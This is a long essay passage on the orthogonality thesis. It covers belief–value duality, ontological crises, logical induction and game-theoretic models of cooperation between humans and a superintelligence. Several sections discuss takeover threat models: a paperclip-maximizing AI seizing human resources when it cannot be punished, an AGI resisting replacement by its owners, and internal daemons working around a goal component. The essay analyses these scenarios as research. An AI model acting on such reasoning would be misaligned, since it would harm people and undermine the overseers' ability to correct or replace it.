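Land's claim would refute the weak form of the orthogonality thesis if it were true of every possible agent. But his evidence comes from minds that evolved, and *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, which defends a later version of his view, covers only agents that have to compete. The pill counts against the strong form only if every route to high intelligence puts the goal of making paperclips at greater risk than other goals.

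### Exchanging probability for value

Taylor's more technical argument is that beliefs and values can stand in for each other. In the expected-utility rule, each state of the world contributes its probability multiplied by a utility. Doubling the probability and halving the utility leaves the product unchanged.

To see this in general, let U(o, w) be the utility of outcome o in state w, so that the same outcome may be worth more in some states than in others. Then:

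1. Choose any positive weight f(w) for each state.
2. Multiply each probability by its weight, and divide by Z = Σ P(w) × f(w) so that the new probabilities add up to one: P'(w) = P(w) × f(w) / Z.
3. Divide every utility in state w by the same weight: U'(o, w) = U(o, w) / f(w).
4. The weights cancel, so P'(w) × U'(o, w) = P(w) × U(o, w) / Z in every state.
5. Adding up the states gives EU'(a) = EU(a) / Z for every action a.

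Since Z is the same positive number for every action, the ranking of the actions stays the same. So the agent with P' and U' makes the same choices as the agent with P and U.

Suppose a factory agent thinks there is an even chance that ore is plentiful, so P = (0.5, 0.5), and values every paperclip equally. Let f = (2, 1), which gives double weight to the state where ore is plentiful. Then Z = 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, and P' = (1/1.5, 0.5/1.5) = (2/3, 1/3). As before, policy A makes 100 paperclips if ore is plentiful and none otherwise, and policy B always makes 40.

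| | Original agent | Reweighted agent |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of plentiful ore | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Value of a paperclip if ore is plentiful | 1 | 1/2 |
| Value of a paperclip if ore is scarce | 1 | 1 |
| Expected utility of A | 50 | 33.3 |
| Expected utility of B | 40 | 26.7 |

The reweighted agent thinks ore is more likely to be plentiful, but cares half as much about paperclips if it is. Both agents choose A, and they would rank any other pair of policies the same way.

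Watching the two agents learn doesn't help to tell them apart. Suppose both commission the same survey as before and the result is "poor", which is nine times as likely where ore is scarce. The original agent's probability of plentiful ore falls to 0.1, and the reweighted agent's falls to 2/11, or about 0.18. Both switch to B, because the original agent now values A at 10 and B at 40, while the reweighted agent values A at about 9.1 and B at about 36.4.

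Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which Lewis used, allows a different exchange, in which the change in a possibility's probability depends on its value. For example, a student might think she is equally likely to pass or fail an exam, and give passing a value of 1 and failing −1. If we multiply each outcome's probability by 1 + V/2, where V is its value, and divide its value by the same factor, passing has a probability of 3/4 and a value of 2/3, while failing has a probability of 1/4 and a value of −2. A student with these new probabilities and values is more optimistic and dreads failure more, but she would rank every piece of news in the same order as the original student. This exchange is impossible if values are unlimited in both directions, because some of the new probabilities would be negative.

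### What Savage's assumption rules out

Savage avoided this freedom by assuming state-independent utility: an outcome is worth the same in every state of the world. This rules out the reweighted agent, which values a paperclip less when ore is plentiful. Under this assumption, an agent's choices fit only one set of probabilities.

Savage's axioms exclude some kinds of dependence on the state, such as preferring lemonade in hot weather and cocoa in cold. But as Baccelli (2021) explains in *Expected Utility in 3D*, they can't exclude the kind in the table, because the change in the probabilities exactly cancels the change in the utilities and leaves every preference between actions unchanged. Stricter axioms about these preferences wouldn't help, since both agents have the same preferences and so satisfy or violate the same axioms.

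Baccelli concludes that an observer could describe every agent that obeys Savage's axioms as believing that all states are equally likely. An agent that never takes precautions against a flood may seem certain that there won't be one, but it might instead not care what happens if there is.

The assumption also depends on deciding which outcomes count as the same. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane point out in *State-Dependent Utilities* that several choices may be reasonable, each leading to a different "unique" set of probabilities.

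Suppose paperclips cost $1 each if ore is plentiful and $2 each if it is scarce. An agent is indifferent between a bet that pays $1 if ore is plentiful and a bet that pays $1 if it is scarce. If a dollar is worth the same to the agent in both states, it must think the states equally likely. But the first bet also pays enough to buy one paperclip, and the second only enough to buy half a paperclip. If a paperclip is worth the same to the agent in both states, it must think scarcity twice as likely as plenty.

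An imagined agent that only counts paperclips has state-independent utility by stipulation. That assumption is much less plausible for a person choosing insurance, who may value $10,000 very differently depending on whether she is healthy or seriously ill.

### Hidden beliefs are not dependent beliefs

The derivation shows that we can't work out from an agent's behaviour which pair of beliefs and preferences it has. It doesn't show that beliefs and preferences depend on each other. A rectangle with an area of 12 might measure 3 by 4 or 2 by 6, so we can't work out the lengths of its sides from its area, but someone drawing a rectangle can still choose each length freely. Likewise, the exchange can start from any probabilities and any utilities, so it doesn't rule out any combination of them.

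There may also be a fact about which pair of probabilities and utilities an agent has. If engineers gave the original agent its probabilities and utilities in separate files, they could open the files and find 0.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* warn that the probabilities and utilities Savage's theorem derives from an agent's choices need not be its actual beliefs and desires. For agents without such files, including people, it is harder to say what would make one description correct.

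The ambiguity in behaviour has limits. In the table, both agents prefer more paperclips to fewer whatever the state of the mine, and neither cares about staples. Baccelli shows that this is typical. If utility can depend on the state, we can infer almost nothing about an agent's probabilities from its choices. But within any state that affects those choices, we can still infer how the agent ranks outcomes and how it compares the differences between them, so no choice of weights turns a paperclip maximizer into a staple maximizer.

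The ambiguity is greater if the agent might think that its choice affects the odds. Baccelli describes a bet that pays 49, 25 or 1, depending on which of three states occurs. An agent might assign the states probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5 and value money in proportion to its amount, which would make the bet worth 25 to it.

Alternatively, it might assign them probabilities of 12/35, 17/35 and 6/35 and value money by its square root. The expected square root is then 5, so the bet is again worth the same as a certain 25. One can think of this agent as believing that it can improve its odds by making an effort, but the effort lowers the utility of the prizes. If such beliefs are allowed, choices don't even determine how quickly utility rises with money, though in this example both agents prefer more money to less.

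Taylor uses the exchange to argue that values are likely to change with intelligence. Intelligence clearly changes beliefs, so if beliefs and values are interchangeable, we shouldn't expect values to stay fixed. But for both agents, the survey changed the probability of plentiful ore without changing the value of a paperclip. An observer may not know which utilities to attribute to an agent, but learning doesn't change any of the candidates. The duality therefore doesn't refute either the weak or the strong form of the orthogonality thesis.

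The difficulty of separating beliefs from preferences causes a more practical problem for anyone who wants to give an AI human values and better beliefs. Suppose engineers copy the utilities from both factory agents into new machines, and give both machines a more accurate probability of 0.5 for plentiful ore. The machine with the original agent's utilities values A at 50 and B at 40, so it chooses A. The machine with the reweighted agent's utilities values A at 25 and B at 30, so it chooses B. The machines choose differently even though the two factory agents behaved identically. To do the same with people, engineers would first have to decide which human dispositions were values to preserve and which were mistakes to correct.

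Taylor also revises the story of the aliens who pay for paperclips, placing the payment in the far future or even in another universe. A person who believed in this payment would never see it, so the belief would direct her life much as a final goal would. If she became more intelligent, she might change her mind about which aliens were honest or what they would accept as a paperclip. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake doesn't need to worry about whether aliens are honest, but it still has to decide what counts as a paperclip, which could become difficult if it learned it was wrong about what the world is made of.

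### When the world model is wrong

An agent's ontology is the set of things and categories it uses to describe its world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility function depends on how atoms move. Then it adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear at all. The utility function no longer assigns a score to any state, so the agent can't plan. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

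AIXI avoids such crises because its goal is about the rewards it receives, which stay the same whatever it comes to believe about their causes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world outside the agent, not its reward signal.

He proposes translating each state of the new model into states of the old one and reusing the old scores. The translation can be uncertain. If φ(o | s) is the probability that the new state s corresponds to the old state o, then the new state's utility is

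U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) × U_old(o), summed over every old state o

To choose the translation from the new model to the old, he also needs one from the old model to the new. A program can test them by starting with a state in the new model, translating it into the old one, predicting the result of an action there, and translating that prediction back. If the translations are good, the result will be close to what the new model predicts directly. The program runs the same test in the other direction and checks whether the two models predict similar observations. It then adjusts both translations to minimize the total mismatch.

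De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one. It matched the second position with the old second, the fourth with the old third, and the middle one about equally with both. The agent therefore still wanted to stand at the right-hand end, which is what most people would expect.

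The translation is less obviously correct for other goals. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four positions. The translation gives the new fourth position a utility of 1 and the new third position a utility of about 0.5, so the agent would go to the fourth. That is right if its designers meant "one step from the right-hand end" and wrong if they meant "two steps from the left". In the old corridor both phrases described the same position, so the designers had no reason to say which they meant.

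De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and it needs too much computation for large ones. He hoped only to start work on the problem.

### Reinterpreting a goal

A defender of the orthogonality thesis can reply that a new ontology doesn't refute the old goal. Quantum mechanics doesn't show that it was a mistake to want a warm room. The agent has to reinterpret its goal in terms of the new physics, and can then pursue it as before. People do this all the time, as when students learn that tables are mostly empty space and still want somewhere to put their books.

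Some goals have no sensible translation into an agent's new beliefs. Chemists once explained fire by a substance called phlogiston, which doesn't exist, and an agent might have wanted to create as much of it as possible. If that agent came to believe modern chemistry completely, it would expect every outcome to contain no phlogiston, so it would have no reason to do anything.

But if the agent still gave the old theory a one-in-a-million chance of being right, that chance would determine all of its choices, because its actions couldn't affect the score in any other case. It would behave like someone who was sure that phlogiston existed, and it would make no progress. This is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, since the agent is just another one with a hopeless goal.

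Taylor objects that reinterpretation usually involves a choice that the facts don't settle. Reinterpretation would be easy if a new theory only added detail to the old one, as when someone discovers what the rooms in a house are made of. It is harder when the old plan of the house turns out to have the wrong number of rooms, connected in the wrong way. An agent could look for the reinterpretation that distorts its old picture least, but it would need a way to measure distortion. Taylor thinks the choice of measure is more like a preference than a requirement of reason.

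For example, an agent might want as many paperclips as possible to exist across the galaxy at noon on a certain day. In Newton's physics, noon on Earth is the same moment everywhere, but in Einstein's, observers moving at different speeds disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. They may therefore disagree about which distant paperclips exist at noon. The agent could adopt the Earth's point of view or average over many points of view, but its original goal doesn't determine which, so two agents with the same goal could choose differently and end up wanting different things.

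This is a good argument for obliqueness. The agent's goal becomes more specific as it learns, and neither the starting goal nor the physics fully determines the result. But it isn't an argument against the weak form, because a highly intelligent agent could have one of the more specific goals from the start.

This problem threatens the strong form of the thesis only if it is harder for an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake than for one that aliens pay to make them. The paid agent also has to work out what the aliens will accept as a paperclip when its theory of physics changes. Its task may be easier, since the aliens might answer its questions, while an agent with a final goal has nobody to ask. But the agent with the final goal can choose for itself what counts as a paperclip, and most of its factory work would be the same whatever it chose. The problem therefore seems unlikely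 to make it much less intelligent.

Gillis (2016), in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, argues that the downside could be enormous. He is impressed by how well people cope with changes in their view of the world, and suggests that they can do so because they don't have one fixed set of goals. A person before breakfast differs from the same person in the evening, and people also carry imitations of other minds. When they make a disturbing discovery, some of these versions handle it better than others, and the survivors merge. The result is a mind that can do radical science but whose values drift.

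If an agent can survive an ontological crisis only by letting its goal change, a paperclip maximizer with a fixed goal could never do the science that would make it dangerous. Gillis expects such an agent to stay weak enough for people to notice and destroy it, and expects any agent that became powerful to have first drifted towards some other goal, perhaps an equally alien one.

If true, this would refute the strong form, and the weak form too if it applied to every possible design. But de Blanc's corridor agent is a very small counterexample, since it adopts a new model, keeps its goal and has no competing selves. Nobody knows whether his method would work for something like the change from classical to quantum physics. Gillis's evidence from people is also mixed. Physicists who learned quantum mechanics completely changed their view of matter, but most of them must still have loved their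 families.

### Agents that can't calculate everything

The arguments from decision theory usually assume an agent that considers every possibility. Taylor points out that no real agent can do this. A factory with 50 yes-or-no decisions has more than 10^15 possible policies, even before accounting for the weather. Real agents take shortcuts, and unintelligent ones are likely to have contradictory preferences.

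As an agent becomes more intelligent, it has both the ability and a reason to remove these contradictions. Suppose it prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. To break the circle by changing as little as possible, it can reverse any one of these preferences, which leaves it ranking the options X, Y, Z, or Y, Z, X, or Z, X, Y. Coherence requires it to break the circle but doesn't determine which preference it reverses. This illustrates the obliqueness thesis, because intelligence changes the agent's preferences and its original preferences narrow down the possible results, but something else has to determine which result it reaches.

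Simple agents also can't have complicated goals. An animal that can't do mathematics, for example, won't value an elegant proof. Taylor is right that both facts make intelligence and values correlated, and that a literal reading of Bostrom's graph would be false. But Bostrom's "more or less" already allows for this. The weak form concerns highly intelligent agents, which can be coherent and still want paperclips.

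Taylor's argument against the strong form is more interesting. She takes the strong form to imply that the length of an agent's program should be roughly

length of the code for its intelligence + length of the code for its goal + a constant

On this view, someone who has built an intelligent staple maximizer can get an equally intelligent paperclip maximizer by replacing only a few lines of code. The replacement could fail if goals and intelligence don't stay in separate parts of the program. If a small, simple component scores possible futures while the other components grow more sophisticated, those other components may develop aims of their own and learn to work around the scoring component. Researchers call a component that does this an optimization daemon. An agent that wanted to keep its goal would need defences against its daemons, and different goals might require different defences.

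Christiano had a similar worry about internal processes, or daemons, that spread and interfere with an agent's goal. This worry is compatible with the weak form of the thesis, provided that an adequate defence is possible. It damages the strong form only if some goals are harder to protect than others. An agent that makes paperclips for money also has to protect its final goal against its own daemons, so a paperclip maximizer is at a disadvantage only if its goal is harder to protect. The agent with the clearest advantage would be one that already wanted whatever its components tend to drift towards. If Land is right that they drift towards more intelligence, an agent that wanted intelligence for its own sake would not need to defend against that drift. Nobody has shown how large this advantage would be.

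### Logical uncertainty

An agent with limited computing power can also be unsure about matters of pure logic, which is called logical uncertainty. In standard probability theory, anything provable has a probability of 1, so a perfect reasoner is never unsure about a distant digit of pi. But a sensible agent that hasn't calculated the digit would give each of the ten possibilities a probability of about 10%.

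Taylor's model of an agent in this position is logical induction, a method she helped develop. It works like a betting market on mathematical statements. A ticket pays $1 if its statement is true, and its price serves as the statement's probability. The method sets prices so that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money. If a pattern in the digits of pi made some tickets too cheap, a strategy based on the pattern could keep profiting, so the prices have to adjust.

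Over time, the price of any provable statement approaches $1, and the price of any disprovable statement approaches zero. The prices of statements that can be neither proved nor disproved from the market's axioms settle between zero and $1, and two markets that began differently may settle at different values. Until they settle, reasoning also keeps changing these prices. For example, if one statement implies another, the second's price should end up at least as high as the first's.

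Some of the market's beliefs therefore converge, while others remain partly free but still change with further reasoning. Taylor suspects that real agents' values are like the second kind. The duality makes this comparison natural, because a permanent disagreement about a statement nobody can settle may be hard to distinguish from a difference in values.

Suppose reasoning can't settle whether a certain statement is true. Policy A makes 100 paperclips if it is true and none otherwise, while policy B always makes 40. An agent that gives the statement a probability of 0.5 will choose A, and one that gives it 0.3 will choose B. Both want only paperclips, and more thought won't bring them to agree. An observer might reasonably conclude that they want different things.

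Both agents still score outcomes by the number of paperclips. Logical induction shows how a limited reasoner's beliefs could be oblique, but a further argument is needed to show that its final goals are too. Logical induction is compatible with the weak form of the thesis, and even supports it slightly by showing that a great deal of thinking need not remove every free choice. It doesn't refute the strong form either, because that form already allows for the difficulty of the goal itself. An agent that made paperclips for pay would face the same unprovable statement and would have no better way to decide between A and B.

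### Noticing that two things are alike

Taylor argues from symmetry that intelligent agents notice when two things they value differently are really alike, and that this changes what they value. An agent might want only paperclips whose wire winds clockwise, then turn one over and see that the wire now winds anticlockwise. Its goal depended on there being two kinds of paperclip, but there is only one. The agent has to reinterpret its goal, and an obvious way to do that is to want all paperclips equally.

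But that agent had made a factual mistake. A different agent might want paperclips only on Earth, even though it knows that paperclips on Mars would be identical and that nothing about Mars would make them worse. Parfit's man is in the same position with his Tuesdays. To move from "these are alike" to "I should value them alike", an agent needs a preference for treating like cases alike. Without one, it can notice the symmetry and keep its other preferences as they are. The argument therefore doesn't weaken the weak form of the thesis, and it barely weakens the strong form, since the agent needs only a little extra memory to store the word "Earth".

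People usually do have such preferences. Someone who values people above dogs because people can think and plan would have a reason to care just as much about a dog that could do the same, though she might not realize this until she considered the case. Most human values are general, overlapping and only half stated, so thinking about them is likely to change them. Two people who began with slightly different values might end up further apart. Taylor's thesis describes people like this much better than it describes an agent that only wants to count paperclips.

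## Separating values from predictions about a community

An agent that lives among others has to predict whether they will keep promises, return favours and punish theft. This section assumes that the agent's final goals are fixed, leaving aside agents that would change their goals to win trust and the question of how evolution made humans cooperative. Under this assumption, what the agent learns about its neighbours can change almost everything it does, but not its final goals.

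### From "cooperation pays" to caring about others

Some writers argue that because cooperation is beneficial, intelligent agents will come to care about others. *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that complex systems tend to settle into cooperation. It compares the paperclip maximizer to a cancer cell, which stops cooperating with the body around it. The essay argues that a superintelligence that understood how much damage such behaviour does would have strong reasons to cooperate, and suggests that it might converge on something like wisdom.

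The premise that cooperation is beneficial is an empirical claim, while the conclusion is about final goals. The premise implies only that an intelligent agent will cooperate for as long as this serves its existing goals. A cancer that kills the patient also dies, but a paperclip maximizer that could manage without the rest of society would not be harmed by destroying it. The essay accepts that the orthogonality thesis is logically possible and rejects it only as a prediction about AI descended from today's language models.

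In a 2026 debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, the AI researcher Craig Kaplan argued that intelligent beings become more thoughtful as they get smarter. He expects a superintelligence to realize that killing everybody isn't a good purpose, just as people don't wipe out all the flowers just because they can. But the paperclip maximizer would kill people to get the iron under their houses, not because killing them was its purpose, much as people who like flowers still dig up meadows to build on the land.

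Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider three ways in which intelligence might make an agent kinder. Kindness might serve the agent's other goals, or the agent might acquire a lasting disposition to be kind or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They argue that these routes are either insufficient or unlikely to work for a highly intelligent AI unless its designers deliberately prepare for them. Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, reports that Fox attributes kindness that serves other goals to other people's ability to monitor, punish and reward. People might not have this power over a superintelligence, and an agent that was kind only because of it would then have no reason to remain kind.

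### A mutual-aid pact

In an invented example, two agents are each deciding whether to join a pact whose members help any neighbour in trouble. For each agent, joining is worth 10 if the other members reciprocate, and staying out is worth 4. If nobody reciprocates, joining is worth 0 to the first agent, which wants only paperclips, and 6 to the second, which values its neighbours' welfare. Each agent's values are on its own scale, so they can't be compared between agents.

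| Agent values | Chance of reciprocation | Expected utility of joining | Utility of staying out | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | 0.7 | 7 | 4 | Join |
| Neighbours' welfare | 0.7 | 8.8 | 4 | Join |
| Paperclips | 0.2 | 2 | 4 | Stay out |
| Neighbours' welfare | 0.2 | 6.8 | 4 | Join |

The paperclip agent joins if the chance of reciprocation is above 0.4. The other agent joins whatever the chance is, because it values even unreturned help more than staying out. If a report lowers both agents' estimates from 0.7 to 0.2, only the paperclip agent leaves.

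While the chance is 0.7, both neighbours help, and an observer can't tell which of them cares. A long record of cooperation under good conditions is therefore weak evidence about final goals. The neighbours behave differently only when cooperation stops paying, so the observer may find out too late which one cares.

Whether cooperation benefits an agent also depends on what the agent wants. Suppose a third neighbour wants above all to owe nothing to anyone, and values joining the pact at only 2 even if everybody reciprocates. No evidence that the others are reliable would persuade it to join. It could agree with the paperclip agent about every fact and still be right, by its own standard, to stay out.

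Values matter to predictions because they affect what people do. Suppose the community has 100 members, and those who join always help while the rest never do. The chance of reciprocation is then the share of the others who have joined. If all 100 want only paperclips and each expects most of the others to join, they all join. If each expects hardly anyone to join, nobody does. Their goals are the same in both cases, and each expectation leads to behaviour that seems to confirm it.

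Now suppose that 50 of the 100 agents value their neighbours' welfare, and that everyone knows this. Those 50 join regardless of what the others do. Each paperclip agent can count on 50 of its 99 neighbours, or about 51%, which is above its threshold of 40%, so it joins too. All 100 agents then help each other, although half of them don't care about their neighbours' welfare. Anyone predicting how the community will behave needs to know how many members have each goal, but doesn't need to share any of those goals.

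### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Agents that care nothing for each other can sustain cooperation without a pact if they expect to keep meeting. Economists usually study this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The first agent's payoffs could be in paperclips and the second's in staples.

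In a single round, each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. So both defect and get 1, although both would have preferred the 3 they would each get if both cooperated.

Suppose instead that they play round after round, and that each responds to a single defection by defecting forever. Let δ, the discount factor, be how much a payoff in the next round is worth compared with the same payoff now. An agent that always cooperates gets

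3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

An agent that defects gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. At a discount factor of 0.8, for example, cooperating is worth 15 and defecting 9. At 0.3, cooperating is worth about 4.3 and defecting about 5.4.

The discount factor δ can combine a preference with a belief. An agent may care less about later payoffs, or it may care about them equally but doubt that there will be another round. For a perfectly patient agent, δ is the probability that the game continues. Evidence that the game will continue can then lead a defector to cooperate without changing its goals.

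Patience makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each agent expects the other to defect forever, defecting is the best reply, however patient they are. Cooperation also fails if both know which round is the last. Neither has a reason to cooperate in that round, so neither can use it to reward cooperation in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

An agent that cares about the other player's payoff behaves differently. Suppose it adds w times that payoff to its own. Against a cooperator, it gets 3 + 3w by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so it prefers to cooperate if w is above 2/3. Against a defector, it gets 5w by cooperating and 1 + w by defecting, so it prefers to cooperate if w is above 1/4. With a w of 0.7, it cooperates with a stranger even if they will play only one round. A selfish agent can also cooperate when the game is repeated,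 but only while more rounds remain.

### When one side can simply take

Permanent retaliation works because each side can hurt the other. Suppose instead that one agent is strong enough to seize everything the other has without being punished. Seizing gives it 20 once and nothing afterward, while trading gives it 3 a round. At a discount factor of 0.8, trading is worth 15 in total, so the strong agent seizes. At 0.9, trading is worth 30, so it trades. The break-even point is 0.85, far above the 0.5 that was enough between equals.

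Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, builds on this line of thought to argue for cautious optimism. He imagines an artificial superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare, wants to make paperclips, and needs zinc that humans own. He then removes the humans' protections one at a time.

At first the humans have a government that can punish theft. Punishment deters the machine only if the humans would carry it out, so punishing must be better for them than tolerating the theft. If it is, the machine buys its zinc instead of stealing it.

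Next, Thompson makes the machine too strong to punish but gives it rivals. Humans who lose everything will move their production to a rival's territory, so a patient machine takes only part of their zinc to keep them from leaving. He calls this skimming. Even if the humans can't leave, a patient machine has a reason to tax them instead of stripping them bare, because people who lose everything have little reason to produce more. In both cases, it holds back if

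δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

where S is what it gets by taking everything now, T is what it gets each round by taking a moderate share, and s is what it gets each round after taking everything. The payoffs 5, 3 and 1 give the earlier threshold of 0.5, and 20, 3 and 0 give 0.85.

In Thompson's bleakest case, the machine has only one chance to take anything. The humans can respond by producing just enough to live on, which leaves little to steal. If the machine wants more, it has to pay in advance. Suppose the trade is worth 10 to it and ignoring the humans is worth 6. It will pay as long as the delay before delivery reduces the value of the trade by no more than 40%. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if the machine is impatient and the humans can neither punish it nor leave.

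Economists have plenty of evidence that people can cooperate without a state to enforce their bargains. Thompson cites work on medieval Maghribi traders and on the diamond industry, among many other cases. But those traders dealt with other humans, whose strength and needs were much like their own.

His condition also depends heavily on the assumption that T is greater than s, so that the machine's income falls after it takes everything. If it could run the mines itself and make 2 a round, the threshold would rise from 0.85 to about 0.94. If it could make 4 a round, it would do better by seizing everything, however patient it was. At a discount factor of 0.95, trading would be worth 60 and seizing 96, and greater patience would widen the gap. A machine that could replace its human workers with better ones would be in this position.

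Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan, but this bargain depends on how long the humans remain useful to it. A machine can expect to live for a million years and still expect to need human zinc for only five of them, and a rapidly improving machine might well outgrow the humans.

Even where his argument succeeds, it doesn't show that the machine would be kind to humans. He allows that the machine might enslave them, and argues that it would then give them food, healthcare and education if this raised their output. If the machine didn't need human goods, humans might have to bribe it to limit its pollution. The machine gives no weight to human welfare at any point in the paper, so the argument is compatible with the orthogonality thesis.

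### Comparative advantage and the option to be left alone

Optimists about trade often appeal to comparative advantage, the economist David Ricardo's principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In his example, England needs 100 hours of work to make a unit of cloth and 120 to make a unit of wine, while Portugal needs 90 and 80. If England makes two units of cloth, Portugal makes two of wine, and they swap one for one, each ends up with a unit of both. England saves 20 hours and Portugal saves 10. Thompson applies the same reasoning to a superintelligence, which might leave zinc production to humans because its computing power is worth more in other work.

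*Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a post on LessWrong, points out that each country gains from trade compared with being left alone. Portugal can refuse a bad offer and make its own cloth. If England's ruler had conquered Portugal, he would still have wanted an efficient division of labour, but whether the Portuguese benefited would have depended on what he wanted. Horses could never refuse, so comparative advantage did not protect them when cars replaced them.

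In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky makes a similar point about land. Ricardo's law doesn't imply that Europeans would have become richest by trading peacefully with Native Americans and leaving them their territory, because the territory may have been worth more to the Europeans than anything its owners could sell them. This is a serious problem for Thompson's humans, because they can use their zinc production as leverage but not their occupation of the land above the zinc.

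### Changing the game without changing the goals

Lawmakers may be able to affect whether trade is worthwhile. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as systems at least as smart as humans that can carry out long plans. Under present law, such a system would belong to a company. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would want to replace it with one that shares 80%, and the AI would have reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein argue that humans and AIs would then be in a prisoner's dilemma in which each side's best strategy is to disable or destroy the other.

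"AI Rights for Human Safety" proposes giving AGIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A contract between humans and AGIs not to destroy each other would be useless, because the victims of a breach might not survive to sue. But an AGI could sell a cancer treatment for computing time, and billions of such exchanges could make continued peace worth more to both sides than winning a conflict.

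Salib and Goldstein expect a promise not to switch AIs off to work less well than private rights. Humans couldn't credibly commit to keeping the promise as AI became more capable, and it would benefit one side mostly at the other's expense. They also warn that private rights wouldn't solve every problem. They take the AI's goals as given and propose changing what will happen if it pursues them peacefully.

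Other papers disagree about whether an AGI would benefit from peace with humans. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a game in which humans can trust an AGI or act against it first, and the AGI can cooperate or fight. If the AGI would gain at least as much from fighting humans who trust it as from cooperating with them, the only equilibrium is conflict, because the humans foresee the betrayal and strike first. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) assumes instead that both sides would gain more from cooperating than from dominating the other, and objects that a one-turn game is too simple.

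That assumption would make a great difference. Suppose each side gets 6 if both cooperate, 5 if it dominates a trusting partner, 1 if both fight, and 0 if it trusts a partner that tries to dominate it. Each side should then cooperate if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same, even if they will meet only once. But distrust could still lead both to fight, just as it can keep everyone out of the mutual-aid pact. The two papers differ over the payoffs, which depend on what the AGI wants and how powerful it is. Even if cooperation is the best strategy in one of these games, real agents may not face the same payoffs.

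### Valuing a norm and expecting it to last

People argued about how to separate facts from values long before the orthogonality thesis had a name. Mongin quotes the British economist Lionel Robbins, who wrote in 1932 that economics deals with "ascertainable facts" and ethics with "valuations and obligations". Mongin thinks Robbins drew the line too sharply, but a simple version of the distinction is useful to anyone who cares about how a community behaves.

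Suppose a farmer leaves eggs by the road with a tin for the money. One villager thinks it's good that people can buy eggs this way, but expects thieves to end the custom within a year. Another thinks the custom is silly, but expects it to last for decades. Neither contradicts herself. If thieves do end the custom, the first villager will have lost something she valued, but she won't have been wrong to value it.

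Her prediction does matter to what she should do. Because of it, she might persuade the farmer to bolt down the tin, or decide that the custom isn't worth defending. The prediction would also undermine any support for the custom that depended on its success. Someone who liked the stall only because it saved the farmer a shop assistant's wages should change his mind if the thefts cost more than the wages.

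The opposite mistake is to expect a custom to survive because it is good. The villager's own approval is almost no evidence that her neighbours will pay. A survey finding that 90% of them approved would be evidence, because people's values affect their behaviour. Mongin imagines an economist who explains pork consumption in East London partly by the fact that Muslims there disapprove of eating pork. The economist can use this fact without sharing their disapproval.

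The stall might fail even with near-universal approval, because one thief could empty the tin every Friday. Similarly, the 100 paperclip agents would all have been better off with a working pact, but every one of them could still stay out of it because of pessimism.

Predictions about a community can also affect whether they come true. If the villager tells everyone that the egg stall is doomed, some people may stop paying. Her neighbours could reasonably ask her to keep quiet, but they would be objecting to the effects of her saying it, and she might still be right about the thieves.

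### Stipulating the facts

When two people disagree about what a community should do, they can try to find out whether they disagree about facts or values. They assume the same facts for the sake of argument and see whether they still disagree.

For example, Anna wants a camera above the egg tin and Bill doesn't. Anna thinks a third of the eggs go unpaid for, and Bill thinks hardly any do. They can first suppose that Anna is right and that a camera would stop nearly all the theft. If Bill would then agree to the camera, they were disagreeing about theft, and the farmer can settle it by counting eggs. If Bill would rather lose a third of the eggs than film the neighbours, counting won't settle it. They should then suppose that Bill is right about the theft and see whether Anna still wants the camera.

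They need to try more than one set of facts. If the two agents in the pact example had supposed only that the chance of reciprocation was 0.7, both would have joined, and they might have concluded that they had the same values. Their choices differ at 0.2. The difference in values is clearest if they suppose that nobody will reciprocate, which also prevents their attitudes to risk from affecting their choices.

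This method avoids part of the problem of inferring beliefs and preferences from choices. An observer who sees Bill oppose the camera can't tell whether he thinks theft is rare or doesn't mind theft. Stipulating the facts means choosing one state of the world and asking him how he ranks the outcomes within it.

However, nobody can stipulate everything. Bill may oppose the camera because he expects it to make the villagers trust each other less, which is another prediction. Anna can add to the story that the camera won't affect trust and ask him again. If he still objects after several rounds, a difference in values becomes more likely, though he may have another fact in mind that he hasn't managed to put into words.

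Some political disagreements would probably remain even if both sides agreed on the facts, because progressives and conservatives may value different things for their own sake. Clearer Thinking's *Do progressives and conservatives hold opposing values?* (2019) reports a survey of hundreds of people that found substantial differences between the two groups in what they considered important in life. But such a survey relies on people's ability to tell what they value for its own sake from what they value for its effects, and many have never had to make that distinction.

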